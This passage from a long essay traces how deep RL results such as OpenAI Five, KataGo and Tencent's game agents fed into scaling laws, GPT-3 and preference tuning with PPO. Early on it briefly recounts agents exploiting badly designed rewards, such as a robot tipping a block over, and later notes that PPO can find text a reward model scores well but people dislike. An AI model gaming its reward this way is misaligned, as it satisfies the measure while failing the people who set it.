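### Failures, simulators and selection

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, was a critic of deep RL who publicly changed his mind. In a February post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that whenever people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

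One of his complaints was how much experience RL needed. The Atari agent Rainbow took 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the human level on the median game, while most people pick up an Atari game in a few minutes. Agents could also exploit a badly designed reward, as when a simulated robot rewarded for raising the bottom of a block learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Even with a good reward, an agent could get stuck on a poor solution. A simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to run learned to move forwards on its back.

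Results also varied by chance. Irpan trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed. Seven learned the task and three failed, which counted as a working algorithm by the field's standards. OpenAI's repeated Dota runs were apparently steadier, but few people could afford such large batches.

Irpan then listed what the successes had in common. The agent could generate almost unlimited experience, usually in a simulator, and its designers had simplified the problem. Many used self-play in a competitive game, and the reward was either clearly defined, like a win or a loss, or frequent. He thought each of these made learning easier but none was strictly necessary. He doubted that faster hardware would fix everything, though he expected it to help with exploration and the need for so much data.

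OpenAI Five had most of these advantages, so its success didn't refute Irpan's list. But two days after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that it had shifted his view of progress in AI. He had credited hardware and software about equally, and now leaned towards 60–40 in favour of hardware. He had not expected plain PPO to handle such a long time horizon. He had also thought the five heroes would need some way to communicate, until he noticed that each one received enough detail about its teammates to work out what they were doing.

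Other results pushed Irpan the same way. The winning entries in OpenAI's Retro Contest, a video-game competition for RL agents, were tuned versions of PPO and Rainbow. Irpan joked that everyone in RL eventually decides that the field has to solve hierarchical RL and exploration, and that both are really hard. He said a researcher could take on one of those risky projects or just "throw more GPUs at it". He still wanted people to work on hierarchy, but he considered more hardware the safer investment. His shift is useful evidence because he had no stake in OpenAI's result and had just published a long argument for caution, but it was a modest one of ten percentage points.

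Two years after Irpan's first post, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. Tessler credited "huge algorithmic advances", such as methods that need less data or learn from human preferences, so the reply supports better algorithms more than scale.

Irpan's point about publicity is the most serious objection to drawing a general conclusion from Go and Dota. Successes are easier to write stories about than failures, although researchers run into failures much more often. If labs scaled up standard algorithms on 20 hard problems, succeeded on four and announced only those, outsiders would see only successes, just as they would if the method always worked.

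Irpan had heard that OpenAI's Universe project, which was meant to train agents on a very wide range of tasks, was too difficult and that not much got done. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari agent on Go, failed and never reported the result. He had no direct evidence and based his suspicion only on how easy the experiment would have been to run.

Labs published some failures, including those of DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents and OpenAI's mistakes on Dota. These reports came from projects that later succeeded or from the first stage of a longer effort, so they don't show how many large projects labs abandoned without publishing a paper.

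The successes also came from a narrow set of problems. Every agent except the robot hand trained in the same game it later played. The team member who wrote on Hacker News had limited the claim to problems with a simulator. People who shortened it to "scale is the bottleneck" dropped that condition, which had made the claim defensible in 2018.

### Later accounts and the Musk trial

Brockman gave a much more dramatic account of the belief's origin in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026), he said that the first Dota bot Jakub Pachocki trained used 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the number of cores and "the AI got 2x better". He said they kept expecting the improvement to stop, but it never did.

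Brockman's figures can't describe the whole project. Going from 16 cores to the 128,000 that OpenAI used in June 2018 takes 13 doublings, or about three months at one a week. OpenAI already had a learning bot in March 2017, so the increase took at least 15 months. Brockman may have been describing only the first few weeks. The meaning of "2x better" is also unclear, since neither Elo nor TrueSkill measures skill in a way that can double. OpenAI's own batch-size experiments on the five-player game showed diminishing returns.

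An account from 2019, long before the lawsuit, supports the general outline. Berner and colleagues wrote that Pachocki and Szymon Sidor set the project's research direction. The two built the first version of Rapid to demonstrate the early benefits of large-scale computing in RL. The group that developed the one-on-one bot, which included Sutskever, also first tested larger batches. This account and Sidor's 2017 remark about scaling up existing algorithms make it likely that the belief began during the one-on-one project. None of these records includes a result for each doubling.

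When Brockman testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk was asking for as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. An early discovery that progress depended on compute helps explain why a non-profit would have needed investors.

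OpenAI had already made that argument outside court. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its research had led it to realize in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute. By its account, it agreed with Musk that summer, around the time of the Dota win, to create a for-profit. In another account of the dispute, OpenAI dated the decision to late 2017. The Dota win may have hastened that decision, but the earlier realization about compute must have had other causes too, because in March 2017 the learning bot was still getting confused against humans.

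OpenAI also had reasons to emphasize compute in 2017 and 2018, when it depended on discounted hardware from Microsoft. But its 2018 post described the shaped rewards, the scripts and the remaining restrictions on the game alongside the claim that existing algorithms scale, so readers such as gwern and Irpan could judge the claim for themselves. The post is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believed than the testimony eight years later. Neither is evidence of how the same algorithms would perform on problems without a simulator.

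## From games to language models, 2018 to 2022

In May 2020, thirteen months after its Dota program beat the world champions, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model trained with almost five times as much compute. Mostly different people built the two systems. The clearest link between the systems is a small group of researchers who wanted to predict how much a larger training run would help and tested their first method partly on Dota.

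### People, machines and money

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists 31 authors. Only four of them, Christopher Berner, Scott Gray, Chris Hesse and Ilya Sutskever, are also among the Dota paper's 25 authors. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who set the Dota project's research direction, are not listed on the GPT-3 paper.

Apart from Sutskever, the people who worked on both Dota and GPT-3 seem to have been mainly engineers. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei thank Berner and Hesse for their work on OpenAI's training infrastructure. Gray helped write the fast transformer code for OpenAI's later study of language models, and Eric Sigler supported the infrastructure for Dota.

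The 2018 paper is a stronger link. Fourteen members of the Dota team made measurements for it and are credited as a group. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish then led the language-model study, with guidance from Dario Amodei, and all three co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Something other than games may have drawn them to AI. In *Building Anthropic*, heuristi.ca's transcript of a conversation among the founders of Amodei's later company, Amodei recalls showing AI results to Kaplan, then a physicist, to convince him that the models were very general.

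People can't have moved over from the robot hand project in the same way, because OpenAI didn't decide to stop its robotics research until October 2020, after GPT-3.

Most of Rapid, the Dota training system, was no use for training on text. About 60% of its cost went on running games and choosing actions in them, whereas a language model learns from text that already exists. The experience of keeping a very large run going for months could still carry over.

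OpenAI was used to paying for large training runs before GPT-3. The figure usually given for OpenAI Five, 770 petaflop/s-days, covers only the optimizers, which made up about 30% of the cost. At the same prices, the whole budget would have bought roughly 2,600 petaflop/s-days of network training, while GPT-3 used 3,640. Microsoft supplied the cluster for GPT-3 and had earlier discounted computing for Dota. It is plausible that Dota made the next large run easier to fund, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone approved GPT-3 because of Dota.

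### The gradient noise scale

In 2018, researchers could train a Dota agent on batches of over a million time steps, while image classifiers stopped benefiting from larger batches at thousands or tens of thousands of images. McCandlish and colleagues wanted to know why these limits differed, and how to find the limit for a new task without trying every batch size.

Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, but with diminishing returns. The gradient noise scale estimates the batch size beyond which extra examples add little. Its simple form is

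$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

where G is the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, and tr(Σ) is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all the parameters. If the squared length of G is 25 and the variances add up to 50,000, the noise scale is 2,000 examples.

The theory predicts that an update with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) times as much progress as a noiseless update. B_noise is a version of the noise scale that also accounts for the curvature of the loss, and it usually differs from the simpler version by only a small factor. In the example, a batch of 200 gives 9% of the maximum progress, 2,000 gives 50% and 20,000 gives 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the progress per update by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

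Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

At the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. A smaller batch uses less compute but makes training take longer. The noise scale should predict this critical size, and measuring it takes almost no extra compute. Each GPU already computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, so comparing the lengths of these gradients with the length of their average is enough to estimate the noise.

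McCandlish and colleagues compared the prediction with the measured critical batch size on a range of tasks, averaging over training:

| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing photos of house numbers | 2 | 40 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 900 | 200 |
| ImageNet photographs | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Atari games | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
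| Dota, one on one | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five on five | 24,000,000 | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The prediction is usually right to within about a factor of ten, which is useful because critical batch sizes range from 40 to several million. The five-on-five row is a weak test because the team could not practically measure the critical batch size and used the Dota project's batch size as a lower bound.

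The Dota team's later experiments give a rough check. Early in training, using a batch eight times larger reached the same rating 2.5 times sooner. Putting those numbers into the trade-off formula gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps, which is plausible for a noise scale that started at 100,000 and rose into the millions.

The noise scale generally rose during training and was larger for harder tasks. It was about a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari, yet a Dota agent didn't need vastly more updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models could therefore come from running more machines in parallel rather than training for longer.

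The noise scale has held up fairly well as an estimate of the critical batch size. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released measurements from more than 400 training runs, on models with up to a billion parameters. Well-tuned runs had similar noise scales, and model size made little difference at the same loss. The noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for image classification and underestimate it for generating text and images. A badly chosen learning rate could change the measurement by nearly a factor of ten.

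### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues applied the same approach to transformers in January 2020. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The loss measures how little probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. With a well-chosen model size and enough data, it followed a power law in training compute:

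$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C_{\min}}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C_c is a fitted constant. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89.

The noise scale work supplied the correction behind C_min. Most of the runs used batches of about 524,000 tokens, which wasted compute while the critical batch size was still small. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depended on the loss and doubled for every 13% that the loss fell. They could then estimate how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch:

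$$C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}}$$

Their fits also showed how to divide a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best plan was to make the model about 5.4 times as large and the batches about 1.7 times as large, with only 7% more updates, so the extra compute could again go into more machines rather than longer training. OpenAI had never had such a formula for Dota. It could see that a run was improving, but it couldn't calculate in advance how much ten times the compute would help.

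GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in that study. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the one used for GPT-2. They used the noise scale to guide batch sizes, which ranged from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model in the series to 3.2 million for the full model. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. It still struggled with some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

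More compute did help, but the 2020 advice on dividing it between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. By the formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. A revised law from 2022 recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that ratio, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ between settings.

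### Why text was a different problem

OpenAI worked on text and games at the same time. It published the first GPT in 2018, while the Dota project was under way. BestHub's summary of a 2023 talk by Sutskever lists RL on Dota and learning by compressing data as two of OpenAI's early strategies.

Kaplan and colleagues gave practical reasons for studying language. People can express and test most reasoning tasks in it, and a great deal of text already exists. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of the same talk, Sutskever made the more ambitious argument that a network that predicts text very accurately has to learn something about the process that produced the text, and therefore about the world. Wojciech Zaremba similarly came to think that pre-training on existing data was more efficient than RL from scratch.

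Amodei has said that his group scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't capable enough to learn well from human feedback. He has also agreed that the scaling work was part of a safety team's effort to forecast AI progress. All of these explanations except those of Kaplan and colleagues came after language models had succeeded, so they may make the choice sound more deliberate than it was. Sutskever didn't think RL was finished. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would follow generative models, Sutskever said he expected a combination of earlier ideas.

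Learning from text avoids several of the problems that made Dota hard. Every token in a document gives the model a correct answer to learn from, while a Dota agent might wait half an hour to find out whether it has won. The model doesn't have to explore to find useful examples, because people have already written them. Text also doesn't become outdated when the model changes, so there is no policy lag. PPO's ability to handle long horizons and sparse rewards was therefore little evidence about whether next-token prediction would scale.

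Useful training data is harder to generate for text than for games. OpenAI could get 45,000 years of Dota play by running more copies of the game, and the game's rules determined who won. No simulator can produce the world's events, or people's reactions to an answer, with similar speed and accuracy. A language model can write unlimited text, but there is no equivalent of Dota's score to measure whether most of that text is true or useful.

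### PPO and human preferences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI used RL for a smaller job, adjusting a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO. People compare pieces of text the model has written, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model, acting as the policy, then writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely.

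The reward model is only an approximation, so PPO may find text that scores well but that people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 1 and has become four times as likely as under the original model. With β = 0.1, the reward is 1 − 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.86. In some experiments, OpenAI varied β during training to keep the total drift near a target. AlphaStar, published the following month, used a similar penalty to stay close to human play.

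InstructGPT applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. It first learned from example answers, then OpenAI trained a reward model and tuned the language model with PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the compute for the largest version:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Learning from example answers | 4.9 | 0.1% |
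| PPO | 60 | 1.6% |

The PPO stage also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because PPO alone had made the model worse on several standard tests. This tuning improved helpfulness to users more than making the model 100 times larger did. About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

OpenAI Five learned almost all of its skills through PPO. In InstructGPT, PPO mostly changed how a model used what it had already learned from text, and this took less than a tenth of OpenAI Five's compute. *DMoERM* (2024) calls PPO the standard algorithm for this kind of tuning, but others also worked. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes alternatives, such as Direct Preference Optimization, that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

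### Whether the games were necessary

Labs might well have scaled up language models without training a program to play Dota. By 2001, researchers had found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017 that deep learning often improves predictably with model size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues call that study perhaps the closest to their own, and McCandlish and colleagues thank Joel Hestness for comments on theirs.

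Sutskever's belief also seems to have begun outside RL. He has said he realized how powerful deep networks were in 2010, when James Martens trained one with ten layers. According to gwern's *‘OA5’ directory*, he told a 2018 audience that scaling RL would work "just like supervised learning". He was applying a lesson from vision and other supervised tasks to games, whereas the Dota story is usually told with the lesson coming from games.

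Amodei's recollections support both accounts. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z in September 2023, he said that GPT-2 convinced him that scaling would keep working. The same month, he told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI strongly believed in compute "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3". But in a 2026 interview transcribed by Cockatoo, he said he had written a document called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. It wasn't specifically about language, and he mentioned AlphaGo, Dota and AlphaStar as the kind of work going on at the time. He also said that GPT-1 had just come out, but both GPT-1 and AlphaStar appeared after 2017, so some of these details can't be right. The document may still have existed, but his memory of what prompted it is unreliable.

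Other labs were scaling up too. Brown and colleagues report that the largest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. Several came from outside OpenAI, including Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one. The transformer made it practical to train such models on many chips, and each increase in size had improved results. This is strong evidence that large language models would have been developed anyway.

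Games better explain the details of OpenAI's approach. GPT-3 was ten times larger than its nearest predecessor, and when OpenAI committed to it, the company had a method for choosing batch sizes based on the noise scale, a forecast of the loss, and engineers who had worked on a ten-month run. Dota contributed to the batch-size method and gave the engineers that experience. The method didn't depend on Dota, though, since most of the tasks that supported the theory were image and text problems. Without Dota, OpenAI might have been slower or more cautious, but it would still have had most of the evidence that led to GPT-3.

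## Did standard algorithms do the work?

Three of the six best-known systems of 2017 to 2019 used a standard algorithm, meaning one whose learning rule was public before the project that scaled it up:

| System | Already published | New | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Monte Carlo tree search, policy iteration, residual networks | Training a network to match its own search | New |
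| AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero's algorithm | Small changes for chess and shogi | Standard |
| IMPALA | Actor-critic learning, importance sampling | V-trace | New |
| OpenAI Five | PPO, generalized advantage estimation, LSTM, self-play | Rapid, surgery | Standard |
| Robot hand | PPO, domain randomization | Automatic domain randomization, in 2019 | Standard |
| AlphaStar | V-trace, imitation learning, transformers | UPGO, the league | Partly new |

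The table doesn't show how much the new parts mattered. Other researchers have since rebuilt some of these systems, studied PPO's individual components, and measured how performance grows with compute.

### KataGo and the cost of AlphaZero's method

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, beat professional Go players after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Leela Zero reached that level with GPU time donated by volunteers. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Tencent built another strong program, PhoenixGo, on the same architecture. Outsiders could repeat the result from DeepMind's papers, so it didn't depend on an undisclosed trick.

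*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a Go program that needed far less hardware than ELF. It overtook ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF used on the same type of GPU. KataGo won about 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF. Wu also estimated that KataGo needed about a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero, but that figure is much rougher, because early bugs slowed Leela Zero's training and it later used games from ELF's networks.

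KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic loop, in which a network learns from the results of its own searches. One of Wu's changes addressed a conflict in that loop between playing more games and searching more deeply. The value estimate learns from who won, so it gets only one noisy result per game and benefits from many quick games. The move probabilities learn from the search, which has to be deep enough to improve on the network's first guess. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and recorded only the full searches for training. At first, a full search used 600 simulations and a quick one used 100, an average of 225 per move. The same compute therefore produced 2.7 times as many moves as using 600 simulations on every move, with two thirds as many full searches.

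Another change separated exploration from learning. AlphaZero adds noise so that the search tries unlikely moves, but a good move may look bad on its first visit and never be visited again. KataGo forced a minimum number of visits to each unlikely move that the search tried. Most of these moves were bad, so KataGo then subtracted the forced visits from the training target, unless the search had found that the move was good. Without this subtraction, the network would have learned to imitate its own exploration.

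Wu also trained the network to predict the opponent's reply, the final score and which player would end up owning each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership prediction locates the mistake, but the result alone doesn't. Global pooling, a change to the network itself, fed averages and maximums from the whole board into layers that otherwise process only small neighbourhoods.

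To measure each change, Wu removed it, trained for about two days and estimated how much longer the program needed to reach the same strength:

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mix of full and quick searches | 1.37 |
| Forced visits, removed from the target | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 |

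These multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspected that the short tests understated the gains, since several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the tests ended, and that differences in infrastructure accounted for some of the rest. The first four changes, which would make sense in many games, multiply to about 3.6, and the last two, which rely on knowledge of Go, multiply to about 2.6. The general methods mattered more, as one would expect from Sutton's essay, but knowledge of Go still helped.

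*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which took several ideas from KataGo, cautions that their usefulness depends on the game. Better methods made KataGo's compute more effective, and its developers then used far more than the original run's 1.4 GPU-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later, stronger networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, roughly 29 times the original run.

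### Tencent's agents for Honor of Kings

The closest thing to a replication of OpenAI Five comes from Tencent, which makes the mobile game *Honor of Kings*. The game is the same kind as Dota 2 but has a smaller map, fewer items and shorter matches, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

Tencent began with one-on-one games. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used self-play, an LSTM, large batches and shaped rewards modelled on OpenAI's. Training one hero took 48 GPUs and 18,000 processor cores, and produced about 500 years of play a day. The agent reached professional level after about 70 hours. It won best-of-five matches against five top professionals, each playing a hero they specialized in, and lost one game in total. At a public event it won 2,096 of 2,100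 games.

Tencent's team did change PPO. PPO doesn't limit the penalty for a bad action that has become more likely, which is harmless when the data is fresh. But Tencent's system trained on games from many older policies, so the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one could be very large. With a ratio of 20 and an advantage of −1, the term in PPO's objective is −20, and a few such samples could dominate an update. Ye and colleagues' version, dual-clip PPO, adds a second clip that stops the term in this example at −3, where its gradient becomes zero. OpenAI had dealt with the same problem by keeping its data fresh, so PPO needed either good engineering to do that or a small change to the algorithm.

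Tencent moved to the five-player game in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reports 40 wins in 42 matches against professional teams and a 97.7% win rate over 642,047 public games against highly ranked players. These tests were much larger than OpenAI Five's matches with professionals. Each experiment used 320 GPUs and 35,000 processors.

This project also found that the standard method worked poorly when the agent had to learn many heroes. OpenAI Five could play only 17 heroes, which allow about 4.9 million pairs of line-ups, while Tencent wanted 40, which allow 214 billion. When the team drew heroes at random for each game, as OpenAI had, training with 20 heroes succeeded in 192 hours. With 40, the agent was still 400 Elo below the target after 480 hours and hadn't converged.

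The team solved this by changing the order of training. They split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a small network on one fixed match-up within each group. A single larger network then learned to imitate all four, and afterwards practised with random line-ups. This took 336 hours in total on the same hardware. Nobody ran the plain method for longer or at a larger scale, so more machines might eventually have made it work. But *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI had tried 25 heroes with thousands of GPUs and found training unacceptably slow.

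### How much of PPO is in the code

Calling PPO a standard algorithm assumes that the published rule makes it work. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing PPO with its predecessor, TRPO. Both try to keep each update small, TRPO with an explicit limit on how far the action probabilities may move and PPO with clipping. OpenAI's standard code for PPO also contained nine details that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescaled the observations, started the network from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate over time.

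Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these details on three simulated robot tasks, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

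The implementation details raised PPO's reward by 17% to 20%. Switching from TRPO to PPO had a less consistent effect. On Humanoid, PPO beat TRPO when neither had the details but lost by 224 points when both did. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details mattered more than the choice of algorithm. These results fit that conclusion, but the 224-point gap is too big to call the choice irrelevant.

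The last row, PPO without clipping, is more surprising. When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, removing the clipping gave results worse than random play. Here the unclipped version nearly matched PPO on two tasks and fell 13% short on the third. The comparison somewhat favored the unclipped version, because the team searched for the best combination of details for it, while ordinary PPO used the standard ones. The policy learning rates selected in that search were also 5 to 7.5 times smaller than PPO's, and the smaller steps may have had the same effect as clipping.

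In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a much larger study at Google, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) reached a somewhat different conclusion about the rule itself. They put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They randomly varied groups of choices together because settings such as batch size and learning rate interact. For each option, they looked at the 95th percentile of the results, roughly the best a researcher could expect after trying 20 combinations of the other settings.

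PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst, probably because neither works well with several passes over the same data. These results are compatible with Engstrom's, because PPO and TRPO both limit the size of updates, so swapping one for the other changes less than dropping the limit.

But some of the obscure choices had large effects. Performance on Humanoid improved by 66% when the policy's last layer started with smaller weights, so that the agent's first actions hardly depended on what it observed. Papers rarely mention this setting. Rescaling the value function's targets was crucial on two tasks and harmful on another, and the authors didn't know why. Clipping the value function, one of the nine details in OpenAI's code, hurt performance.

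A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sums up this research by calling the implementation "part of the algorithm". For OpenAI Five, this means "existing techniques" included a lot of accumulated know-how. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. But both PPO studies used small networks and at most a few million steps, so we can't infer from them which details mattered in a run with millions of steps in every batch.

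### Scaling laws for agents

If scale was the bottleneck, researchers should be able to predict how much an increase in scale will improve performance. They now have formulas for this in a few games simpler than Dota. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier work. Andy Jones in 2021, and Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros in 2023, found that the Elo of AlphaZero agents rises predictably with training compute. Jones, who worked with the board game Hex, also showed that this relationship changes predictably with the size of the game.

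Single-player games are harder to study because scores can jump. An agent may improve for a long time without earning any reward, then suddenly reach a new source of it. To avoid this problem, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023 measured an agent's performance as the least training compute that would produce an equally good agent. If training an agent that good takes at least 10¹⁶ operations, its performance is 10¹⁶. This measure helps researchers decide how large a network to train, but it can't forecast a score because it is defined in terms of compute.

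Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Elo instead. They had every pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Their learning rule was A2C, an actor-critic method from 2016, and their games were Starpilot, a simple shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with a dungeon to explore. They fitted their curves to runs of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations. For Craftax, with C as the number of operations, the fit was

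$$\text{Elo} = 224\,\log_{10} C - 1987$$

Ten times the compute therefore adds 224 points, so the larger run beats the smaller one on about 78% of levels. For Starpilot, the gain was 241 points, and the larger run wins on 80% of levels. At 10¹⁸ operations, both predictions came within about 45 points of the best measured result.

For comparison, letting the same agent try each level ten times and keep its best score would add 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a reference slope. If ten attempts are compared with one attempt by an equally good agent, the best of the eleven has a 10/11 chance of being among the ten, which corresponds to a 400-point gap. In games that allow retries, a tenfold increase in compute at test time could therefore add more points than a tenfold increase in training.

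The team then trained one agent per game with 10¹⁹ operations. On Craftax, the agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published agent. This is strong evidence that an old learning rule can improve a lot with scale. But the new agent was far from sample-efficient, since it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier one used 4 billion.

The forecasts were less accurate here. Both agents finished about 80 Elo points below the prediction. In Craftax, the final tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points over the best result at 10¹⁸ operations, less than half of what the formula implies. Even at 10¹⁸, curves fitted to the game score predicted much less accurately than curves fitted to Elo. The final budget of 10¹⁹ operations is only 0.12 petaflop/s-days, less than 1/6,000 of what OpenAI Five used, so these fits don't establish a law for games like Dota.

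### When a larger network does worse

In the language-model studies, a larger network was nearly always better if it had enough data, but larger networks don't help RL agents as reliably. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that making the policy network too wide could significantly reduce performance, and on one task the best policies had only 16 to 32 units per layer. Widening the value network did no harm. Two hidden layers were enough for both networks.

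In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the better of two network sizes switched twice as compute increased. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller at three times that, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. They think this happened because the agent was replacing one skill with another. It first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy, then learned to find the dungeon entrance, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting. An agent that forgets an old skill as it learns a new one doesn't need extra capacity, and the smaller network gets more practice from the same compute because each step uses less.

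The agents' success rates support this explanation, since fighting declined just as dungeon visits began. A language model in training has to fit a growing body of text and can't drop half of it, whereas an RL agent's data and the benefit of a bigger network both depend on what the agent currently does. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law could cover every environment.

Over a wider range of compute, larger networks did help. With ten times the compute, the best plan in both games was to use a network that needed about 2.7 times as much compute per frame and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula for language models allocated much more of the increase to network size. Zheng and colleagues widened networks of a fixed depth that already had modern features such as layer normalization, which keeps signals at a similar scale from layer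 to layer. Their results therefore don't show that the plain networks of earlier years would have benefited as much.

### New rules and new ideas

The claim that no new learning rule was needed holds up well for Dota and the robot hand, and nearly as well for *Honor of Kings*, where Tencent's only change to PPO was one extra clip, but it is not true of AlphaGo Zero. A2C's result on Craftax suggests that researchers in 2018 had underestimated old learning rules.

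The results depended on new ideas as well as standard algorithms and more compute. KataGo's fifty-fold reduction in compute equals between five and six doublings. Even at the pace OpenAI measured in 2018, one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training runs took about 19 months to grow that much. Rerun's fivefold reduction in Dota came from knowing how to set up the training, with PPO unchanged. Tencent's 40-hero agent depended on a training schedule that OpenAI didn't have.

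These ideas concerned which games to learn from, what else the network should predict, in what order to practise and how to initialize the last layer. They were not the advances many researchers had been waiting for, such as hierarchical RL or a new theory of exploration. They are easy to leave out when describing a project as "PPO plus scale", and several of them came from people who were short of compute.

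## Data hunger, restricted games and exploitable agents

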